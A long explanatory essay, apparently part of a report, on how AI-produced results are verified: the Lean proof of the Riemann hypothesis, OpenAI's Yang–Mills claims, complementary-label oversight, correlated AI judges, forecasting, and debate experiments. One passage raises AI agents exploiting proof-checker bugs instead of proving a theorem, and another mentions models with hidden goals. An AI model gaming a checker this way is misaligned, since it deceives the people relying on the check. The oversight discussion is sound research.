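The most detailed log is in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 modules without an error and confirmed that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 supporting files with the official copies and found them identical. This comparison matters because an altered library could give a familiar name, such as that of the zeta function, a different meaning.

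Sutherland ran these checks using Claude Code, a product of the company behind the proof. That would be a serious weakness if everything depended on his report, but other people compiled the code themselves, and a checker applies the same rules whoever runs it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the whole proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

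Two of Sutherland's runs with Lean's official kernel were still unfinished on 22 November, although that kernel had accepted every module separately. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the whole file, so someone else had presumably finished a run.

### Whether the code states the right problem

News reports disagreed about whether outsiders had compared the formal statement with the actual problem. Hindustan Times, in an article that quotes a post from 24 November, wrote that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported doing so. This was already out of date, because three days earlier the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified "both the statement and the proof", and their criteria treat the statement as a separate question from the proof.

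Mathlib's definition fits on one line of code. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes s = 1 because the true zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires a function to have a value at every input.

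Readers also need to know that Mathlib's ζ is the Riemann zeta function. They don't have to follow how the library constructs it, because the library contains proofs that it equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it has a derivative everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

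The history of the definition is reassuring too. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote that statement, so Tao's worry about AI models writing their own statements doesn't apply here.

Alpöge also claims to have proved the *generalised Riemann hypothesis*, a name slightly broader than the result. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the theorem covers Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Similar conjectures about many other L-functions remain open.

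### Why one checker wasn't enough

Lean's kernel has had bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof would instead look for a bug to exploit. Breitner says he has seen agents do this only when somebody told them to.

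The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would catch alone (slides from the developers of Lean, 2026). A public collection now contains 36 checkers. Nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the Riemann proof in just under 28 minutes. Another, lean4lean, initially stopped on five of the 175,187 modules because they exceeded a limit on the number of steps, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

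Separate programs protect against programming mistakes, but they all implement the same rules of logic. If those rules allowed a proof of a false statement, every correctly written checker would accept that proof. Breitner created con-leche to address this problem shortly before Alpöge's release. According to the joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is sound, which most mathematicians also assume.

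People must still trust whatever program checked the proof about con-leche, the computer that runs it, and the program that exports a Lean library as a raw list of logical steps. The export contains nothing that can run, which protects against malicious code in the source files. But several checkers read the same export, so a fault in the exporting program could cause errors in all of them. Sutherland checked the separate modules with lean4lean and the official kernel without using the export, which makes such an error much less likely.

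James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99 per cent. Xataka reports that Sutherland later told Scientific American the chance of anything being wrong was "approximately zero". Sutherland's estimate seems better, because he is closer to the checks and a range of programs agree.

### Kepler's twelve referees

Mathematicians had before faced a proof too large for its reviewers. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who spent four years on it and then said they were 99 per cent sure it was correct.

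Their verdict is hard to use because it doesn't identify a doubtful step that another mathematician could examine. Four more years of the same work might have raised the figure only slightly. Referees of a proof this size must also divide the work and trust each other's reading. An error can survive where two parts meet if each referee thinks someone else has checked the connection.

Hales decided that only a computer could settle the matter. He announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003, and it completed a formal proof in August 2014. The project formalised a version of the argument that Hales had reorganised for the purpose, so it showed that the conjecture is true and that his general strategy worked, but it did not certify every line the referees had read.

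Hales and his colleagues spent more than eleven years on Flyspeck, writing a formal proof from one meant for people. The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day because it was already in code, so they only had to run the checkers and compare the statements. Flyspeck is more fairly compared with Claude's work producing that code, which still took only weeks.

### Five physicists and a secret manuscript

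OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October. The prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning it contains no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It said its models produced the written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. It also claimed proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, and for what it called a completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics.

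According to Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), David Gross leads the committee, and the other members are Jaffe, Douglas, Klebanov and Nekrasov. Its task was to assess the manuscript and decide what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the members said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

On 10 November, the committee members said they were satisfied about pure Yang–Mills theory. They published their assessment with the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the code corresponds to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, and they continued to withhold it. So they met their own standard mainly by trusting Lean to check the reasoning and using their expertise to judge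 the statement.

That is a sensible division of labour, but it weakens the case for secrecy. If the committee didn't need to understand the manuscript to be convinced, others could have made the same checks had OpenAI published the code straight away. OpenAI had finished that code ten days before its announcement. On the day it announced the Yang–Mills result, it also claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and to have disproved a well-known hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. It released the AI's output for both.

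Mathematicians objected that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. A group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI on releasing its results called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued that the committee had left a misleading claim unchallenged for a month because people who knew the subject couldn't examine it.

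The committee released the manuscript in late November, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". In a defence quoted in Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the members said that OpenAI had brought them a claim they hadn't expected or asked for, and that they thought it was their responsibility to check it before distributing it. The defence would be stronger if OpenAI had also waited to announce the result. One commenter on Woit's blog compared the arrangement to a preprint site that publishes the titles of extraordinary papers but not the files.

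### What "existence" means

The remaining dispute is about the theorem itself. Mathematicians usually try to construct a theory of this kind by replacing space and time with a grid, then studying what happens as the grid becomes finer. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of ever finer grids approaches a limit. Another sequence might approach a different limit, just as 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains one part that stays at 0 and another that stays at 1. The argument also establishes little about the limit's properties.

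Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes proofs of existence by compactness unless the solver also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit. Woit says that OpenAI proved this weaker kind of existence, and that its claim to have solved part of the prize problem is therefore untrue. The committee judged that the proof meets the requirements of the first part. Its members include Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the exclusion. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone".

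Woit's polemical tone doesn't affect his objection. He is right if the Lean theorem establishes only that a limit exists, and wrong if it includes the properties of the limit that the official description requires. A specialist can investigate this by reading the formal statement and its definitions, without reading 1,147 pages or a million lines. Running more proof checkers wouldn't help, because they would all confirm the same theorem.

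The two cases differ most in how the problem was stated formally. Mathlib already had an agreed one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For Yang–Mills theory, someone had to choose what "existence" should mean and express it in code, and experts disagree about the resulting definition.

The evidence for OpenAI's other physics claims is much weaker. Woit calls the committee's assessments of quantum chromodynamics and of the supposed completion of the Standard Model highly incomplete. He adds that the theory presented as that completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. Even a flawless proof about that theory wouldn't justify OpenAI's description of it as a completion of the Standard Model.

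### How each check could fail unnoticed

Outsiders have to trust the competence and honesty of a committee or panel of referees, and the way its members split the work. Mistakes can go unnoticed because members share a background, or because each defers to a colleague on the hardest part. Secrecy makes this worse, since an outsider who would have spotted the error never sees the argument. OpenAI also appointed the Yang–Mills committee itself, whereas an open release would have brought in critics it hadn't chosen. This doesn't show that the committee's members were biased.

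Anyone relying on a Lean certificate has to trust the statement, the checkers and the computers. A random computer fault is unlikely to explain the Riemann result, because dozens of machines would have had to make the same mistake. A flaw in a checker is more plausible, and people couldn't have detected it from the conclusion alone, because nearly everyone already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true.

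People can look for such a flaw directly, though, because a checker that accepts one false statement can usually be made to accept any statement, including 0 = 1. Anyone who suspects that Alpöge's code exploits a bug can try to prove something absurd with the same trick, while there is no comparable test of a referee's judgment.

Such tests can't reveal a mistaken statement, so people have to read the statement to check it. Many people could compare the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis with a textbook. A committee of specialists is most valuable when the statement is long, new or open to interpretation, as it was for Yang–Mills theory.

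The Clay Mathematics Institute uses a slower check before awarding a prize. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk. The institute's rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, remain there for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. A library of Lean code may not qualify, so the delay is not evidence that the institute doubts the proof.

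### A second proof, written by hand

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University told mathematicians about another proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI describes it as a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier but hadn't finished writing it, and they are still working through it.

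If Masullo's proof is correct, it will confirm the theorem by a route that doesn't involve Claude, Lean or any proof checker. Mistakes in the two proofs are therefore unlikely to have the same cause. But his draft can't confirm that Alpöge's argument is sound, because a true theorem can have a flawed proof. For the same reason, the Lean certificate gives Masullo's readers almost no evidence about whether his 900 pages are sound. It may even make the pages harder to check. Before November, a reader who suspected a mistake could hope to show that the proof's conclusion was false, but that conclusion is now known to be true.

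The draft also depends on other people's work. A paper can cite a published theorem without proving it, and an error in that theorem would undermine the new proof. The code in Alpöge's library, by contrast, depends directly only on Mathlib, in which Lean has checked every proof.

If mathematicians asked an AI model to formalise Masullo's draft, the model might repair the argument instead of translating it, as with OpenAI's paper. The risk is greater here because the model could take steps from Alpöge's library, so reviewers would have to forbid it from using the library.

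For now, the draft adds little to the evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it may matter more for understanding. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says that no human yet understands Alpöge's proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the proof's methods, but an argument written by a person may be easier to learn from.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

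Alpöge's proof was verified quickly partly because it was famous. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released several hundred mathematical manuscripts. OpenAI counted 722 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, Mehta gives 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Searches up to December 2026 found no figure for how many OpenAI had formalised and no organised plan for reviewing the rest.

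Suppose that half of the 722 have Lean proofs. If each of the other 361 needed two referees for two weeks, reviewing them would take 1,444 weeks, or about 30 years of one person's work. That is optimistic for manuscripts that experts find almost impenetrable. For the 361 with Lean proofs, somebody would still have to compare each formal statement with the claim, which at two days each would take about three working years. On these assumptions, Lean would save a lot of labour, but the remaining work needs specialists in hundreds of different problems.

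Volunteers are unlikely to check every result. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, but few will do the same for a result that only a handful of researchers care about. Errors in such a manuscript could go unnoticed until somebody relies on it, and by then other AI-written papers may have cited it.

Formalising more mathematics in advance would help. Mehta reports that the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. If its definitions are right, future authors in that field can use them instead of writing their own, as Alpöge used Mathlib's zeta function. Checking those definitions is another large task, but heavy use makes some errors easier to find. When hundreds of theorems depend on one definition, a mistake in it will probably make some of them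 impossible to prove. A definition that appears in only one of OpenAI's manuscripts isn't tested in this way.

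## Specialists who can only say which answers are wrong

The program Lean can check every step of a proof that no mathematician has read. Medicine and finance have no program like that, so people must judge the answers. Each expert knows only part of what a hard question requires. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure it isn't heart disease. Researchers call a judgment that a particular answer is wrong a *complementary label*, and a judgment that gives the right answer an *ordinary label*.

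Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use complementary labels, which identify an answer as wrong, to estimate how often an AI system is right about questions that no single expert can answer. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where they outperform their supervisors. Their formula is correct under its assumptions, but no specialist took part in the experiments, and a program produced all the labels from known answers.

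### From rejected options to an accuracy estimate

Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. With four options, the specialists might be a cardiologist, an oncologist, a neurologist and a gastroenterologist. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes gives them an ordinary label, which identifies the correct option, and a no gives them a complementary label, which rules out one option. The AI model answers the whole question separately.

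Suppose the model is right on 70 of 100 questions where the specialist said no. It can't have chosen the rejected option on those 70, because that option is wrong. On the other 30, it chose one of three wrong options, and about a third of the time that was the option the specialist rejected. The model therefore chose the rejected option on about 10 questions and avoided it on the other 90.

The researchers see only the 90 and have to work backwards. If A is the model's accuracy and q is the share of questions on which it avoided the rejected option, then

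1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The formula works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be the rejected one, which is why the researchers choose the specialist at random. If specialists could choose what to reject, they might pick the most obviously wrong option. The model would usually avoid that option too, and the estimate would be too high.

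It takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label, or about 3.9 in this example. With 100 labels, the estimate of 70 per cent has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points if the labels are ordinary and 9 points if they are complementary. Reducing the error to 4.6 points with complementary labels takes about 386 of them.

Yin and colleagues also combine the estimates from ordinary and complementary labels, giving more weight to the more precise one. With 100 ordinary and 300 complementary labels, the ordinary estimate would get 56 per cent of the weight, and the standard error would fall to 3.4 points.

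If the yes answers count too, it takes about 2.25 questions to specialists to match one ordinary label. A simpler method is to ask specialists about the same case one after another until one says yes or only one option remains. This also takes 2.25 questions on average, and it reveals the right answer to the case. With 16 options and a model that is right 20 per cent of the time, asking in turn takes about 8.4 questions, while the random protocol takes about 13. The random protocol is therefore most useful when each case can go to only one specialist.

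### Experiments with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues first tested the formula on four sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, answered the general, medical and science questions. GPT-4.1 nano answered the mathematics questions, once directly and once with step-by-step reasoning. A program simulated the specialists by rejecting wrong options at random. Most estimates started from 300 labels, but those for the science set started from only 120 because the set was small. The table gives each model's estimated accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

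| Questions | Options | Full answer key | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Enough complementary labels to match precision | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (MMLU-Pro) | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics, direct | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
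| Mathematics, step by step | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 83.9 |

Some of the close matches are partly luck. On the ten-option questions, 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The combined estimate came within a point of the full answer key on four of the five tests, but it used far more data. On the ten-option questions, it used 2,700 complementary labels in addition to the 300 ordinary ones.

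Two further tasks had answer options that correspond roughly to professional fields. In the first, the model matched medical abstracts with categories of disease. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4 per cent from ordinary labels, 68.8 per cent from complementary labels and 69.7 per cent from the two combined. In the second, it matched Japanese companies' financial reports with 16 industries. On 496 reports, the estimates were 19.4 per cent from ordinary labels and 10.8 per cent from complementary labels, and the complementary estimate had a typical standard deviation of 16 points within a run. On a larger set of 3,269 reports, the estimates were 21.7 per cent from ordinary labels, 26.6 per cent from complementary labels and 22.6 per cent from the two combined.

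The finance estimates vary widely because there are 16 options, so one more caught mistake per 100 labels lowers the estimated accuracy by 15 points. The simulation was also generous, because it used each known answer to reject every wrong option. Real specialists who rejected all of those options would have found the answer by elimination.

The last experiment used complementary labels to improve an AI system. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, search for better ways to organise a language model's work, such as having it draft several answers and then choose one. They normally score each design against known answers, but here they used complementary labels instead. The best designs got 47.2 per cent on the science questions, 88.1 on mathematics and 68.9 on medical abstracts. Yin and colleagues report that both programs produced better designs than those made by hand.

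These results are encouraging but noisy. The programs chose designs using only 88 science questions. With one complementary label for each, a design's estimated accuracy would have a standard error of about 12 points. Yin and colleagues also ran each search with two scores, q and the estimate of A, and reported the better result. On medical abstracts, ADAS reached 61.6 per cent with q and 67.8 with A. They attribute such differences to A's greater variance, but A always rises and falls with q, so the two scores rank designs identically on the same labels. The gap must come from how the search responds to the size of the scores, or from chance.

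### Mistaken specialists and missing answers

The formula assumes that specialists never reject the right answer, but people sometimes do, even on easy material. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed everyday photographs to online workers, gave them four possible labels and asked them to pick a wrong one. Between 2.8 and 5.2 per cent of their choices were the right label, depending on the set of images. The workers also tended to pick certain labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile", a bias that Yin's random assignment would prevent.

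Suppose 4 per cent of the rejections in the four-option example are mistaken, independently of the model's mistakes. The model will often have chosen the right answer that a specialist rejected, and that answer will be wrongly counted as an error. The model's estimated accuracy falls from 70 to 63 per cent, or to 46 per cent with ten options.

If the specialists make their mistakes only on questions that the model also gets wrong, the model's estimated accuracy rises instead, to 74 per cent. On those questions the specialists reject the right answer, which the model didn't choose, so its answer never matches the rejected option. To correct the estimate, researchers would need to know the specialists' error rate and how often the specialists and the model are wrong on the same questions. Measuring that overlap requires some questions with known answers.

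Simulated labels can also make training look easier than it is. When Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on the workers' labels instead of simulated ones, the accuracy of one standard method fell from 64 to 35 per cent on a ten-label task. They attribute the drop mainly to mistaken labels.

The right answer must also be among the options. If a patient has a disease that isn't on the list, all four specialists will correctly say no, and the model can't be right. Its answer will still differ from a randomly chosen rejected option three times in four, so the formula will give an accuracy of 25 per cent.

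Specialities can overlap even when the answer options don't. A cardiologist and an oncologist might both say that heart damage caused by chemotherapy falls within their field, although the answer key allows only one of them to be right. Yin and colleagues acknowledge overlapping fields, along with biased and uncertain answers, and suggest adapting existing methods for imperfect complementary labels. They also suggest that some open-ended problems could be turned into multiple-choice ones. For example, engineers looking for a software fault could each say whether it lies in their component. This helps if the fault lies in a single component, but it may come from how two components interact.

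Even when every assumption holds, the method estimates a system's average accuracy and can't establish that any particular answer is right. In the four-option example, if the model's answer isn't the option that a specialist rejected, the chance that it is right rises from 70 per cent to 78 per cent, because 90 of every 100 answers pass this check and 70 of those are correct. A new scientific claim is harder to check because it doesn't come with a complete list of alternatives. Specialists might rule out age and sample storage as explanations for Goodfire's blood marker without thinking of the real explanation.

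### When a majority beats its members

Another way to judge a single claim is to ask several people and take a majority vote. *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, gives conditions under which this works. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50 per cent, the majority in a larger odd-sized group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below 50 per cent, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

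If eleven independent reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. This matters for claims beyond the reviewers' knowledge, where a plausible mistake may mislead most of them.

Reviewers' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose eleven reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they always judge independently, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If in one case out of five they all give the verdict of the same textbook, which is also right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 88 per cent of the time overall.

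Statisticians summarise this loss with an *effective number* of voters. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine voters with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more voters with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

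Those figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

The majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

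Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many items, but ambiguity can't explain all of them. On items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. On a different test, where the models picked the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation between errors was 0.39 across model families and only slightly higher, about 0.44, within the two families that had more than one model. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Kohli also cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models. There, on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

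More capable models may share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair was known to be better. The three models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On the same pairs, ten judges built from five smaller, openly available models provided as much evidence as about 3.75 independent judges.

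The smaller models were still less accurate as a panel. Their majority was right only 60 per cent of the time, with ties counted as errors, compared with 93 per cent for the three stronger models. A mixed panel of six strong and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models, at 91.5 per cent. On another test, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel scored 71 per cent and the three strong models 68. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, and a panel with more of it can still be less accurate.

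Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. In one test, Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare responses to 100 questions. The result was statistically significant in 79 per cent of repeated samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52 per cent when they treated each question as one piece of evidence. They recommend measuring judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers, then using that set to choose a voting method.

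The evidence that people are more independent is weaker. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent voters on the same items, but the estimate comes from sampling the pool of human labels as if the labellers were interchangeable. The labellers weren't specialists, and researchers who trained together or rely on the same papers may share more of their mistakes.

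### Collecting judgments in rounds

A vote also doesn't record how confident each reviewer is or why. The *Delphi method* collects both. Experts first give their estimates and reasons separately, usually anonymously. A coordinator then shows everyone a summary, and they revise their answers over one or more rounds. Someone who knows a decisive fact can change the others' minds, and a junior member can disagree without confronting a famous colleague. The first round also records disagreements that a joint verdict, such as the Yang–Mills committee's, can hide.

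The exchange makes later answers less independent, though. If the group adopts one member's mistaken argument, its second-round agreement will be misleading.

Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, tested a two-round method of this kind. Participants read claims from early papers about the pandemic and estimated the chance that each would *replicate*, or hold up in new data. They gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, then revised these after seeing and discussing other people's answers. Other researchers carried out the replications, which provided results for scoring the forecasts. The main analysis included 29 claims.

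After the discussion, 61 per cent of the experienced participants' forecasts and 69 per cent of the beginners' were on the right side of 50 per cent. Someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66 per cent of the time, because 19 of the 29 did. Discussion didn't improve the experienced groups' pooled forecasts, which were right 69 per cent of the time before it and 64 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance with so few claims.

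### Betting on whether findings will replicate

Larger studies of pooled forecasts have had better results. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would replicate. The participants answered a survey, then traded in a *prediction market*, where they bought and sold contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 0.7 tokens means the market's forecast is roughly a 70 per cent chance of replication. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* traces this approach to judging scientific studies to Robin Hanson.

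If a forecast above 50 per cent counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, and one below 50 per cent as a prediction that it would not, the markets were right for 76 of the 103 findings and the average survey answers for 68. About half of the findings replicated, so always giving the same answer would have been right for only 52. Both methods overestimated the replication rate, which was 49 per cent. The average market price implied 63 per cent, and the average survey answer was 61 per cent.

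The markets' accuracy varied a lot between fields. They were right about 18 of 21 social science findings from *Science* and *Nature*, but only 11 of 18 findings in economics, the same score as predicting that every finding would replicate. More recent evidence suggests that surveys are a useful but imperfect guide. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a correlation of 0.48 between average survey forecasts and the outcomes of 26 replications, compared with 0.56 in the study by Gordon and colleagues.

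Forecasting can also fail badly. Marcoci and colleagues describe a project that tested established social science theories in new settings. Prediction markets and surveys were right only half the time about its 22 tests. In another project, experts forecast whether five cancer studies in mice would replicate. None replicated, and the experts were right in only 30 per cent of cases. If eleven such experts had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 8 per cent of the time.

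Pooled forecasts may be most useful for deciding what to test. If forecasters agree that a finding will almost certainly replicate, a laboratory could spend its money on a more doubtful one. But the forecasts can be checked only if somebody tests some of the claims, preferably including ones the forecasters thought were safe. A market could forecast whether Goodfire's blood marker will work at another hospital, because a trial there would settle the bets. A market on whether an AI model has a hidden goal would be much harder to run, because an audit that found nothing wouldn't settle them.

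## Debate experiments and arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Suppose an AI model supports a claim with a 1,000-step argument, and one step that the claim depends on is false. A reviewer who checks 50 steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the error. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take 950 checks. Random checks work better when errors are common. If ten steps were false, 50 checks would find at least one of them about 40 per cent of the time. Random checks will usually miss a single fatal error, but they are a good way to estimate what share of statements are true, which is how the evaluators of Kosmos used them.

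This matters for scalable oversight because people supervising a more capable AI system can't read everything it produces. They need help finding the step that decides the matter, and a second AI system as capable as the first could provide that help.

### Leading a judge to one disputed step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person who may know much less than either system decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

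Counting prime numbers shows how this can save the judge work. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The other system, Bob, disputes the claim, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half with the wrong count, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | True count | Half that Bob disputes |
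|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime, and Alice loses because 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but the counts for the two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one half's count is false too. The judge did four additions and tested one number. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds. An argument of 1,000 steps would take about ten, if Alice had to say each time what the argument had established by the halfway point.

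Debates in ordinary language are less tidy. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate stays on the passport and leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and prices, on the assumption that each system has picked its strongest point.

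A judge who can only check proposed solutions can settle questions whose answers come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough idealised debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect play, which could require unlimited computing power, and they call it only an analogy. For real systems, debate depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has to be tested by experiment.

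The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by two agents that argued for different digits. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

### People who know less than the model

Experiments with human judges need questions that the judges can't answer but somebody else can grade. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who grade the results only at the end. This puts the participants in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that the experts can tell whether they succeeded.

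Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants could chat freely with an Anthropic model that often made mistakes. Four people answered exam questions from many subjects. Another four answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

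| Who answered | Exam questions (per cent right) | Timed story questions (per cent right) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone. They learned to ask for quotations they could look up in the story, and to ask the same question in several ways to see whether the answers agreed.

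They may have learned this partly because the researchers showed them the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a new scientific claim. The groups were also very small, and Bowman and colleagues left out one exceptionally good participant from each because the design requires people who know less than the model. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 84 exam questions, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right.

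### Debates with human judges

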